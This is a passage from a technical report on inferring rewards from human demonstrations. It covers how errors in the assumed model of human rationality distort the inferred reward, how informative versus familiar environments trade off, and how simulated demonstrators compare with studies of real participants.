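Practice may not reduce errors, however, when tasks require people to work out new rules. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), people had two hours to solve up to 75 puzzles in random order. They got faster but slightly less accurate, possibly because of fatigue, and practice on earlier puzzles didn't seem to help with later ones. Difficulty also varies widely between similar tasks. *Reason to Play* (2026) reports that 32 people learning video games failed to win 24.4% of the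 levels they played, ranging from 7.4% in one game to 46.3% in another.

These studies measured success and speed, not β, and some of the improvement may come from more accurate beliefs about the controls. They still make it doubtful that a β measured after practice will apply to someone's first attempt in a new environment. Suppose a person chooses correctly 95% of the time by the end of calibration, then 60% of the time in a new maze. With a gap of 1, the learner will treat each choice as 19-to-1 evidence when the correct ratio is only 1.5 to 1.

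Long observation can reduce this problem. In one case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyze, a person repeats the same choice while their estimates of the rewards become more accurate. A learner that knows β can count how often the person picks each option and find the rewards that would produce those shares. Early mistakes matter less as the choices accumulate. ED-BIRL used only two demonstrations in each maze, so a person in a similar study would always be near the start of the learning curve.

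## How errors in the human model become errors in the reward

More demonstrations correct the effect of random mistakes, but they make a learner more confident in whatever a repeated mistake suggests. This holds for all the errors described so far.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a learner compares the true reward with its reverse, as in the example of the ten choices. After n choices, of which a share p fit the true reward, the odds for the true reward are

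e^(βn(2p − 1)) to 1.

If the person picks the better option 60% of the time and the learner has fitted β to that rate, β is about 0.41. After 100 choices, the learner favors the true reward by about 3,300 to 1. If a false belief makes the person pick the better option only 40% of the time and the learner keeps the same β, it favors the wrong reward by about 3,300 to 1 after 100 choices and by about 11 million to 1 after 200.

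The value of β affects only how fast the odds grow, while their direction depends on whether p is above or below one half. Randomness alone cannot take p below one half, because even someone who picks blindly chooses the better option half the time. A systematic error can take it below one half because it always pushes the person toward the same wrong option.

When there are more than two possible rewards, the learner eventually settles on the one whose predicted behavior is closest to the person's actual behavior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

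D = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/m(a)], summed over the available actions,

where p(a) is how often the person takes action a and m(a) is the probability the human model gives it. If the person chooses correctly 80% of the time and the model predicts 95%, the divergence is 0.14. For the blue-tile detour it is about 4, because the model gives a probability of 1.8% to something the person almost always does. Random error does no lasting harm if the true reward still has the smallest divergence. Systematic error can make a false reward fit better.

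### A small bias that causes a large error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a small divergence guarantees a small error in the reward. Their learner picks the single reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. They represent a reward as a list of numbers θ and measure the error as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They chose not to measure the reward lost in a new environment, because some environments magnify even a small error.

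Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to push a lever. For any human model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who differs from the model as little as one likes, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong:

1. Start from the reward the learner infers, and pick a true reward far away from it.
2. Let the person behave as the model predicts for that true reward, except in a tiny window around each recorded action.
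3. Inside the windows, raise the probability density until the recorded actions are the person's favorites.

The windows are so small that they barely affect the divergence, but all the recorded actions fall inside them, and the learner's model attributes those actions to the wrong reward. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ sets whether they prefer high or low numbers. When the person picks 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1. θ is actually near 0, but people with that reward greatly overvalue a narrow range of numbers around 1.

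According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards, but the proof supports only about a quarter of that squared distance. For example, if θ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25.

Such a case would be extremely rare. If each demonstration has a 1% chance of falling inside the windows, the chance that ten independent demonstrations all do is 1 in 10²⁰. Hong and colleagues also consider it unlikely, since the bias must occur at exactly the recorded actions. A false belief about a ledge is a more realistic danger, and it causes a large divergence because it changes what people usually do.

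### When the error has a limit

Hong and colleagues also proved a positive result. Under certain assumptions,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ̃ is the inferred reward and θ\* the true one. D is now the average divergence over the states the person visits, for the true reward only. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value.

Assume unlimited demonstrations, and let L(θ) be the average of −log m(a) over the person's actions. A lower L means a better fit.

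1. Even a perfect model of the person could not bring L below some value H, because the person's choices are partly random.
2. At the true reward, L is H + D.
3. The learner picks the θ̃ with the lowest L, so L(θ\*) is at most D above L(θ̃).
4. If L curves upward at a rate of at least c, moving from θ̃ to θ\* raises it by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².

Steps 3 and 4 together give the bound. It limits the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value.

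Hong and colleagues make the strong assumption that exactly one reward fits the demonstrations best, which is false in the standard CoinRun level. They also define the true reward as the one a learner with a perfect human model would infer from the same demonstrations, so their bound leaves out the random error from having only a few demonstrations.

The other main assumption is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action curves downward by at least c as θ changes. This excludes a person who becomes less likely to take an action as θ rises and then more likely again, though sensible people can behave this way. In a 3-by-3 grid in the paper's appendix, moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A learner that sees someone move up can't tell a low θ from a high one, and a small error in its model may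 move the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

Even when the assumption holds, c can be small. For a choice between two options that differ in value by θ, with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses the better option. The curvature is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and 0.0475 for someone who chooses correctly 95% of the time. With c = 0.0475, the limit on the squared error is 42 times the divergence. If people behave the same way whatever their reward, the curvature is zero and the error has no limit.

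Hong and colleagues also derived limits on D for particular biases. For someone with false beliefs about the dynamics,

D ≤ 2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and Δ is the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities the person believes in and those the learner uses. A similar formula covers a person who discounts later rewards more than the learner assumes. These limits are too loose to serve as estimates. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, a Δ of only 0.01 allows a divergence of 8, twice that of the blue-tile detour.

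### Tests of the bound

Reward errors in simulations were less severe than the worst case. Hong and colleagues used three grids with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, some lava and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move, and others were too impatient. In all three grids, small divergences from the human model went with small reward errors. The same false belief about the dynamics caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others because it changed behavior more there.

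The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. They then recorded ten people playing, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they failed to allow for gravity. A program trained to imitate all ten served as the demonstrator. The learner's human model was a blend of near-optimal play and this program. As the program's share rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

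This is encouraging, but the blend moved the learner's model straight toward the program that produced the data. A researcher who improves a model by adding one bias at a time may take a less direct route. Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't quite establish their conclusion that better human models steadily improve the inferred reward, because an error can rise while its upper bound falls. In Milli and Dragan's counterexample, the model that predicted behavior better was worse at inferring the reward.

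### Which wrong models are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which wrong human models still lead to the right reward, whatever reward the person has. They assume unlimited demonstrations in one environment, which show how often the person takes each action in each state. The learner then looks for a reward that would produce this behavior under its human model.

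The inferred reward can be held to one of two standards. It may need only to have the same best policies as the true reward, or it may need to rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors three common human models tolerate. In the maximum causal entropy model, a person seeks reward but also benefits from keeping their choices random, so the value they place on an action includes the benefit of randomness at later steps.

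| The learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choices | None | None (even a correct model leaves the ranking open) |
| Boltzmann-rational choices | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

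The Boltzmann-rational model can meet the weaker standard even if a person's error rate differs from state to state, as long as the best action is still the most common one in every state. Someone who looks only four steps ahead, and so always turns toward the near reward at the fork, fails this condition.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does harm when demonstrations are few. With unlimited data from one environment, however, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, provided the person's true β is the same in every state. If the person is less reliable near lava, their β is lower there, and the inferred ranking can be wrong even with unlimited data.

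### Slightly wrong dynamics or discounting

Skalse and Abate proved that errors about the dynamics or the discount factor can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies under almost any natural human model. They expected small errors to have small effects, but left the question open.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, returned to this question with a measure of distance between rewards called STARC. It removes the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies, scales the rest to the same size, and measures the remaining difference. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means the rewards are unrelated. Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used because it can be large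 between a reward and its double, which rank policies identically, and small between two tiny rewards with opposite signs, which rank them in opposite orders.

Using STARC to measure the distance between the learned and true rewards, they proved that even the smallest error in the discount factor or the dynamics rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Suppose a person can go straight to an exit for a reward of 5, or through a side room that gives a reward of 900 on entry and −1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.89, the room is worth 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10, which is more than 5, so the person goes through it. With 0.90, the room would be worth 0 and the direct route would be better. A learner that assumes 0.90 must infer a reward that makes the room the better route at 0.90, which reverses the routes' true order at that discount factor.

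Their example for the dynamics is a grid where the floor may be slippery. On a slippery floor, a step to the right goes straight or along either diagonal, each with probability one third. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so someone who believes the floor is slippery behaves the same under either. If the floor is not slippery, a step to the right goes straight, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

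Skalse and Abate also proved that a small change in observed behavior can reverse the inferred ranking. With β = 1, a person who gains 0.01 by turning left instead of right turns left 50.25% of the time, and a person who loses 0.01 by turning left does so 49.75% of the time. Mistaking one person's reward for the other's would do either of them little harm, but it is a complete reversal under STARC, which rescales rewards before comparing them.

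These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. The side-room example depends on two huge amounts that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might avoid such pairs by restricting the rewards it considers, provided the true reward remains among them. Hong and colleagues' experiments did this by leaving only one number unknown. The optimistic results from those experiments are most relevant to problems with a few unknown quantities that the demonstrations can identify. A learner that allows any reward in every state has much less protection against such pairs.

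*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper in the same framework, likewise finds that a wide class of human models is not robust to errors in the dynamics or the discount factor. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reaches a more favorable result for learning from comparisons instead of demonstrations. It studies problems where some information is hidden and the learner has only an estimate of the dynamics. With suitable settings, the bias from errors in the learner's beliefs about the hidden state shrinks in proportion to the square root of those errors.

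### Irrational behavior can reveal more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that simulated people with certain biases revealed more about the reward than rational ones did, as long as the learner knew the bias. In one grid, a rational person always walks around a hole to a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so a learner that knows about this limit can tell which value the nearer reward has.

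Random mistakes can help in a similar way. A perfect chooser always picks the better of two options, however small the difference. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1 and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2, so their error rate shows how large the difference is to them.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated problems, each with 64 possible rewards. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias made 30 steps of behavior more informative about the reward than a rational person's. The exception was a bias in how people weigh gains and losses. The researchers picked the best strength for each bias from the same results, so the comparison shows that biased behavior can be more informative but provides little evidence about typical biases.

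Another simulation used drivers who each had one of four possible rewards. A learner with the correct model gave the true reward a typical probability of 50% when the drivers planned 3 steps ahead, 44% when they planned 5, and 25% when they planned 7, which is no better than guessing. The drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward.

A wrong model of the human harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. When the learner assumed Boltzmann-rational choices with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. Learners that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did learners that mistook a short planning horizon for impatience or vice versa.

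Fixing β at 10 may cause part of the damage, since fitting β helped Ghosal and colleagues' learner with short-sighted people. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act in a biased but informative way, such as planning only a few steps ahead, but they did not try this with real people.

### What choosing the environments adds

A learner that chooses its environments affects both c and D in Hong and colleagues' bound. It tends to raise c because it selects environments where behavior depends strongly on the reward. The matrix H that Villin and colleagues use to select environments measures a curvature closely related to c. The learner may also raise D if those environments are unfamiliar to the person. If a designed environment makes c four times as large and D ten times as large, the bound on the squared error becomes 2.5 times as large.

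The choice also affects how much each environment counts. Suppose the reward has one unknown number, and the behavior in environment i, taken alone, would lead the learner to estimate it as θᵢ. If hᵢ is the curvature there, the estimate from all the environments together is roughly

θ̃ ≈ Σ hᵢθᵢ / Σ hᵢ.

Suppose a person's behavior in a familiar maze gives the correct estimate, 10, with a curvature of 1. The person misjudges a designed maze, so their behavior there gives an estimate of 0, with a curvature of 9. The combined estimate is 1 because the human model gives behavior in the designed maze nine times as much weight.

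Villin and colleagues bound the loss in each environment by the product of the information still available there and a measure of the learner's remaining uncertainty. Both factors depend on the human model. If that model is wrong, both can approach zero while the learner converges on the wrong reward, and well-chosen environments may only make it converge faster.

Selecting environments by their predicted informativeness also tends to favor those where the human model is wrong. The learner is likely to have overrated the environment it ranks highest. Suppose 100 mazes are equally informative, and the learner's predictions have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be too high by about 2.5 on average.

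If the person acts at random in an overrated maze, the learner may waste a demonstration without inferring a false reward. The maze misleads the learner consistently only if the person's error makes their behavior fit a particular wrong reward, as the false belief about the ledge does. Selection could help in some cases, since a rule that favors high stakes may choose mazes where people take more care.

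None of these works proves or tests the claim that selection makes such errors more common. Hong and colleagues' grids show that a false belief can distort behavior more in one layout than in another, but those layouts weren't picked by a selection rule. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern a fixed environment. Villin and colleagues' extension to imperfect experts doesn't cover someone who misjudges only the unfamiliar environments. A direct test would put the same biased demonstrators in both selected and random environments, then compare the errors in the inferred rewards.

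## Choosing between informative and familiar environments

A learner can learn little from demonstrations in an environment that separates two rewards well in theory if people make too many mistakes there. Kleine Buening and colleagues use one rationality coefficient for every environment, and their maximin Bayesian regret rule doesn't account for differences in how often people make mistakes. Letting the coefficient vary with the environment allows a fairer comparison between environments.

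### What one choice is worth

Expected information gain is the amount by which a learner expects a choice to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If β_T is the person's rationality coefficient in environment T, the gain from watching one choice a there is

I(T) = H(a|T) − E[H(a|R,T)], averaged over the rewards R in the learner's belief.

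H is entropy, and both terms depend on β_T. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, because people don't always pick the better option.

Suppose two equally likely rewards favor opposite options. In a familiar environment, the better option is worth 1 more than the other, and β is 3. In a designed environment, it is worth 3 more, but the environment confuses the person, so β falls to 0.5. The first term is 1 bit in both environments. The second is 0.28 bits in the familiar environment and 0.69 bits in the designed one. The table shows the first term minus the second.

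| Environment | Value gap | β | Correct choices | Information from one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits |
| Designed, as it is | 3 | 0.5 | 82% | 0.31 bits |
| Designed, as a learner with a fixed β of 3 expects | 3 | 3 | 99.99% | 1.00 bits |

A learner that assumes β = 3 everywhere will choose the designed environment and get less than half the information it could have had. It will also treat each mistake there as evidence favoring the wrong reward by about 8,000 to 1, when the correct ratio is 4.5 to 1.

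In this example, the information gain depends only on β multiplied by the value gap. The gap is three times as large in the designed environment, so that environment is the better choice as long as β there stays above 1, which is a third of its value in the familiar environment. The designed environment yields 0.91 bits at β = 1.5, but only 0.09 bits at β = 0.25.

The designed environment can also be the better choice when the familiar one is uninformative. If the gap in the familiar environment is 0.2, a choice there yields 0.06 bits, a fifth of what the designed environment provides even with β at 0.5. In the standard CoinRun level, the gap is zero, so a choice yields no information.

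A learner can seldom determine β_T before the person has tried the environment, but it can assign probabilities to possible values. If it gives 3 and 0.5 equal probability in the designed environment, its expected gain there is 0.56 bits, and it prefers the familiar environment. If it observes a choice in the designed environment anyway, a mistake shifts its odds by a factor of 10, instead of the 8,000 that would result from assuming β_T = 3.

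Ghosal and colleagues simulated learners that used the correct β only to choose what to ask for, or only to interpret the answer. The learners could request demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot. In one test, the simulated people were very unreliable at demonstrations and very reliable at comparisons, and the correct β mattered more for choosing. In another, the learner overestimated everyone's reliability but still mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable type of feedback, so the correct β mattered more for interpreting them. In the two-environment example, a learner that chooses badly but interprets correctly loses 0.41 bits, and one that also interprets badly loses 1.68 bits more.

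### When information gain stops measuring progress

A learner can become more certain without getting closer to the truth. One way to measure its progress toward the truth is the average change in the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. This equals the expected information gain if the learner's model of the human is correct. The table shows the progress from one choice in the designed environment for four kinds of behavior.

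| The person's behavior | Information available to a learner that knows how they behave | Progress if the learner assumes β = 3 | Progress if it assumes β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99.99% of the time | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Right 82% of the time | 0.31 | −1.37 | +0.31 |
| Takes the same option whatever they want | 0 | −5.49 | −0.37 |
| Wrong 82% of the time | 0.31 | −9.62 | −1.06 |

In every row, a learner that assumes β = 3 becomes almost certain after one choice, so its uncertainty is no guide to whether it is wrong. The progress of −1.37 in the second row is equivalent to a drop from 50% to 19% in the probability it assigns to the true reward.

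The last two rows describe systematic errors. The third could represent players who all avoid a harmless ledge, and the fourth could represent a person who hasn't noticed that two buttons are reversed. A learner can get as much information from someone who is reliably wrong as from someone who is reliably right, but only if it accounts for the reversal.

Statisticians have the same problem when they choose experiments. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), when the model is wrong, expected information gain can favor designs that look highly informative but aren't. The paper proposes choosing designs as if an opponent could distort the model by a limited amount. The opponent concentrates this distortion on the designs that look most informative. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead uses a form of Bayesian updating that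 allows for a flawed model, both when choosing an experiment and when interpreting its results. Either approach could make a learner more cautious about an extreme maze, but both address experiments in general, not human demonstrators.

### Do informative questions make people less reliable?

The most direct human evidence comes from surveys. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical products that differ in attributes such as price. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 of these experiments on two product categories, which varied the number of attributes and how much the options differed. A more statistically efficient design should give more precise estimates from the same number of answers, but people answered less consistently as efficiency increased. This pattern held regardless of the number of attributes,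 and it remained after the analysis allowed for differences in taste.

This supports letting β fall as an environment becomes more informative. However, the survey questions were probably hard because people had to weigh more differences at once, not because they misunderstood how something worked. Louviere et al. warn in the *Journal of Choice Modelling* that the set of questions people receive can affect how variable their answers are and how sensitive to price they appear. A researcher could mistake that apparent sensitivity for a real preference.

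### Choosing questions that are easy to answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that show a person two paths and ask which one they prefer. A popular earlier method, volume removal, chooses questions that should rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. To find out how fast someone wants a robot to reach for a plate, it might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second. That question splits the range of speeds in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. The paper shows that volume removal even gives its highest score to a pair of identical paths. Expected information gain scores that pair at zero, because knowing the person's reward would not help predict their answer.

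Fifteen people tested both methods in two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people tested them while watching a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

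These results show that avoiding near-ties helps real people, but Bıyık and colleagues modeled people's answers with the same level of randomness for every question, so a question counted as easy if its options differed greatly in value. The designed environment with a gap of 3 would therefore count as easy, even if the person found it very confusing. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of its human model.

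Later work tries other ways to reduce the effort. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, use a language model to help choose questions that are both informative and easy, and report that people became better at answering them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot tell people what to pay attention to. Their human model gives each feature of a path, such as its distance from a laptop, a separate rationality coefficient:

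P(path A) ∝ exp(Σ βₗwₗφₗ(A)), summed over the features l.

Here φₗ(A) measures feature l along path A, wₗ is how much the person cares about it, and βₗ is how much attention they give it. If βₗ is 0, the person chooses as if the feature did not exist.

Twelve people answered questions about how a simulated robot should carry a mug of coffee. In some conditions, the robot first named the feature it was unsure about. This improved the inferred reward (p < 0.001), made the questions easier and reduced people's workload (p = 0.002 for both). The researchers had given the robot the correct feature to ask about, which it would normally have to work out from earlier demonstrations.

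Directing attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one uncertain feature, learning was fast at first, then got worse as the questions continued, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Choosing questions actively doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. Results were mixed in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which included a test with preferences from crowd workers. Its method assumes that one person gives all the answers, so disagreement between workers may have contributed.

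### Designed environments tested with people

*CRED* comes closest to testing designed environments with people, although its 25 participants compared routes instead of acting. The routes were for a robot carrying coffee over a cluttered table and a delivery robot on a street map. The learner could rearrange the objects on the table or change the road surfaces. The researchers told participants which behavior to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that the inferred reward could be checked against a known one. Each person answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The table shows the medians.

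| Measure | Designed environments | Random environments and paths | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The designed environments did significantly better in every comparison except accuracy against random environments on the table task. They were also easier for people than the fixed environment, so an informative environment need not be difficult.

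The methods also differed in how they produced the paths, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the environments. In the designed environments, each path was good under some plausible reward, while the random paths didn't have to reach the goal. In simulations of the street task, random paths in random environments had done at least as well as the designed ones, but real participants found the random paths harder to interpret, and the learner's accuracy was lower.

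The participants could also see everything the learner had changed. The researchers made a less visible change in Lunar Lander, where they varied the wind, but they tested those environments only on simulated users.

Demonstrations and answers to questions about paths are both choices from a set of options, and the same formula measures the information in each. But someone comparing two finished paths doesn't have to plan a route, work the controls or predict what an action will do. As Ghosal and colleagues point out, a bias in how people perceive the dynamics would affect their demonstrations but not their judgment of completed paths. *CRED*'s participants might have found the same environments much harder if they had been steering.

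A learner that needs an unfamiliar environment could therefore use comparisons there and demonstrations in familiar environments. This may mostly reduce physical effort. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with a separate group of 12 who gave demonstrations by moving a robot arm by hand. Physical demand was far lower for answering questions (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant (17.4 against 24.2).

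### Keeping designed environments familiar

Four precautions could reduce the mistakes people make in designed environments. Researchers have tested parts of them, but no study seems to have checked whether any of them improves the reward inferred from people's demonstrations there.

The simplest way to keep an informative environment familiar is to make small changes to one the person already knows. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest moving objects or adding obstacles, and note that a different car, location or time of day also counts as a new environment. An experienced driver has already practiced under many such conditions. The learner doesn't need every environment at the start, so a designer can begin with slight changes and build stranger environments only if important questions remain.

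A learner could enforce this by choosing the environment with the highest

I(T) − λd(T,T₀),

where d(T,T₀) is the number of changes from the known environment T₀ and λ is the penalty for each. If λ is 0.05 bits, a maze with 12 changes and an expected gain of 1 bit scores 0.40, while one with two changes and a gain of 0.72 scores 0.62. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a similar cost for questions that are hard to interpret, and prove that the learner should stop asking when even the best remaining question has a negative score. They tested the stopping rule only in simulation.

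The penalty rules out some of the most informative environments, and the number of changes is a poor measure of how strange an environment feels. Adding one wall to the maze with the fork was enough to mislead a person who looked four steps ahead, and altering gravity also counts as a single change.

A limit on planning depth deals with the extra wall. For each reward it considers plausible, the learner works out what a person would do if they looked only h steps ahead, and compares this with what they would do if they planned fully. It uses the environment only if the two agree. With h = 4, the learner accepts the maze whose far reward is four steps away and rejects the one whose far reward is six steps away. The limit makes it harder to learn about distant goals, and it depends on a good estimate of h. In the gem-collecting experiment, people planned as deeply as each problem required,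 which suggests that a fixed limit may sometimes exclude environments people could handle.

Practice before recording should raise β, but it takes time that could be used to record more demonstrations. Suppose there is time for five attempts in the designed environment, where β starts at 0.5. If the learner records all five, the majority choice will be correct about 95% of the time. If the person practices four times and β rises to 1.5, the single recorded choice will be correct 99% of the time. If β rises only to 1, practicing is no better than recording all five attempts.

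People improve quickly when they first use robot controls, which supports letting demonstrators practice, but the studies that found this did not involve inferring a reward. Ghosal and colleagues let all their participants practice as much as they liked, so their study can't show what difference practice made. If a learner designs a new environment each round, demonstrators may also need to practice again each time.

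Using several moderately informative environments instead of one extreme one protects against an isolated misunderstanding. With β = 3, one choice with a gap of 3 changes the odds by a factor of about 8,000, and so do three choices with a gap of 1 if they all agree. If the person misjudges the extreme environment, the learner favors the wrong reward by about 8,000 to 1, but if they misjudge only one of the three moderate environments, the learner still favors the true reward by about 20 to 1.

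This protection requires two more demonstrations, and it is unnecessary if the human model is right. If β is 3 in every environment, the single extreme choice is correct 99.99% of the time, and the majority of the three moderate choices 99.3%. The best support for this approach comes from the two ED-AIRL tasks, run with simulated experts, in which random environments did at least as well as chosen ones. The moderate environments must also differ in whatever might confuse people, since a player who fears ledges will misjudge all three if each has a ledge.

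## Simulated demonstrators compared with real participants

Most of the evidence that designed environments help comes from simulated demonstrators, which are programs that act on a known reward and an assumed model of human behavior. Because the reward is known, a researcher can compare it directly with the one the learner infers, which isn't possible with a real person, whose true preferences are unknown. Programs also cost little, don't tire, and can repeat a task exactly with a single bias switched on or off. They can cover a wide range of rewards as well. To test *CRED*, for example, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of preferences, sorted them into ten clusters, and gave each of ten simulated users the preferences at the center of one cluster.

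### Testing a human model on its own output

A test with a simulated demonstrator is circular if the demonstrator chooses its actions with the same formula that the learner uses to interpret them, as in the maze experiments with ED-BIRL. More demonstrations then lead the learner to the right reward function wherever the environments can identify it. Such a test can reveal a programming error, a bad approximation or a method that needs too many demonstrations, but not a wrong assumption about people, because the simulated demonstrator was written to satisfy that assumption.

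In the altered CoinRun level, a simulated coin-seeker goes left with a probability of 95%, so a learner that goes by the majority of three choices would identify simulated coin-seekers 99.3% of the time. If 30% of real players think the ledge on the left is deadly and always go right, the same learner would identify only about 70% of real coin-seekers. Simulating more players would not reveal this drop, because every simulated coin-seeker goes left with the same 95% probability.

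A more realistic reward removes only part of the circularity. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates people choosing between two answers written by a language model. A larger model, trained on real human feedback, gives each answer a reward, and the simulated person chooses by the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1. The larger model's preferences are more complex than the behavior of the models being trained, which the paper gives as a reason to expect the results to carry over to people. But the choice rule still produces only random errors.

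A researcher can avoid this circularity by giving the simulated person a bias that the learner doesn't know about, as Chan and colleagues did. This shows how much harm a given bias would do, but researchers need to study real people to find out which biases are common and how strong they are.

### Designed layouts tested on people

Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023), in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, ran the human test closest to this report's subject. Their learner infers a task rule instead of a reward. The rule lists places to avoid, places to visit at some point, and any required order, such as adding milk before flour in a recipe.

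The learner favors the strictest rule that the demonstrations obey, because each constraint in a rule doubles the probability of a demonstration that satisfies it. Suppose a demonstrator may visit blue and green in any order but always visits blue first because it is nearer. Ten demonstrations then support an unnecessary "blue before green" constraint by 1,024 to 1. A single visit in the other order would count heavily against the constraint, since the learner assigns rule-breaking a very low probability.

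A new layout can prompt that visit. Six objects on a coarse grid allow over 50 billion layouts, too many to search, so the learner builds one:

1. It uses random layouts until it is fairly sure which objects the person must avoid and which they must visit.
2. It takes the order constraints it believes most strongly and reverses them one by one, stopping at a contradiction or, sometimes, at random before that.
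3. It places the objects to avoid, a starting point and the last goal, and computes the best path that avoids those objects.
4. It places the other goals along this path in an order that fits the reversed constraints, then shifts the objects slightly.

A demonstrator will probably follow the path if they have no reason to keep the old order, revealing that the order was a coincidence. If they go out of their way to keep it, that is evidence that the order is part of the rule.

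Twenty university students with little knowledge of robotics used a keyboard to move a simulated robot around a flat screen. They had to visit four colored diamonds and avoid two maroon rectangles. Each group of five followed a different rule about the order of visits, which the researchers explained in ordinary language. Each person gave ten demonstrations in a fixed layout, ten in random layouts and ten in designed ones, for a total of 600 across all participants. The researchers randomized the order of the three sets.

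The error measure was the Jaccard distance between the true rule and the inferred rule. This is the share of sequences allowed by only one of the rules, out of all those allowed by at least one. For example, if all 24 orders are acceptable but the learner infers that blue must come before green, which allows only 12, the error is 0.5.

| Required order | Orders allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green, yellow | 1 | All three kinds of layout worked well |
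| None | 24 | Fixed layout led to an overly strict rule; random layouts did much better, designed ones best |
| Blue before green | 12 | Fixed layout failed to converge and random layouts made slow progress; designed ones converged within ten demonstrations |
| Blue before green and yellow | 8 | Designed layouts again had an advantage |

Participants sometimes broke the rules, which made the learner's estimate fluctuate, but the final estimate was still more accurate with designed layouts than with the others. Sobti and colleagues conclude that people are near-optimal demonstrators in this kind of task.

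Under all three rules that left people any freedom, the designed layouts did better than the one layout people saw ten times. This is good evidence against general pessimism about designed environments. The participants were not experts, they faced a new designed layout each time, and the learner had chosen those layouts by assuming people would plan like an optimal program. If novelty alone ruined demonstrations, the designed layouts should have done worse.

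The task was forgiving, though. Participants could see the objects, steer the robot freely and read the rule in the instructions, so there was little to misunderstand. The learner also recorded only which objects they touched and in what order, so wobbly steering or an unnecessarily long path made no difference if the order stayed the same.

Inefficient paths are more likely to mislead a learner that infers rewards than one that infers rules. Sobti and colleagues' learner used the optimal planner only to choose layouts. When it interpreted a demonstration, it checked whether the person had obeyed each candidate rule, not whether they had taken the best path. An IRL method would treat an inefficient path as evidence about what the person likes or dislikes.

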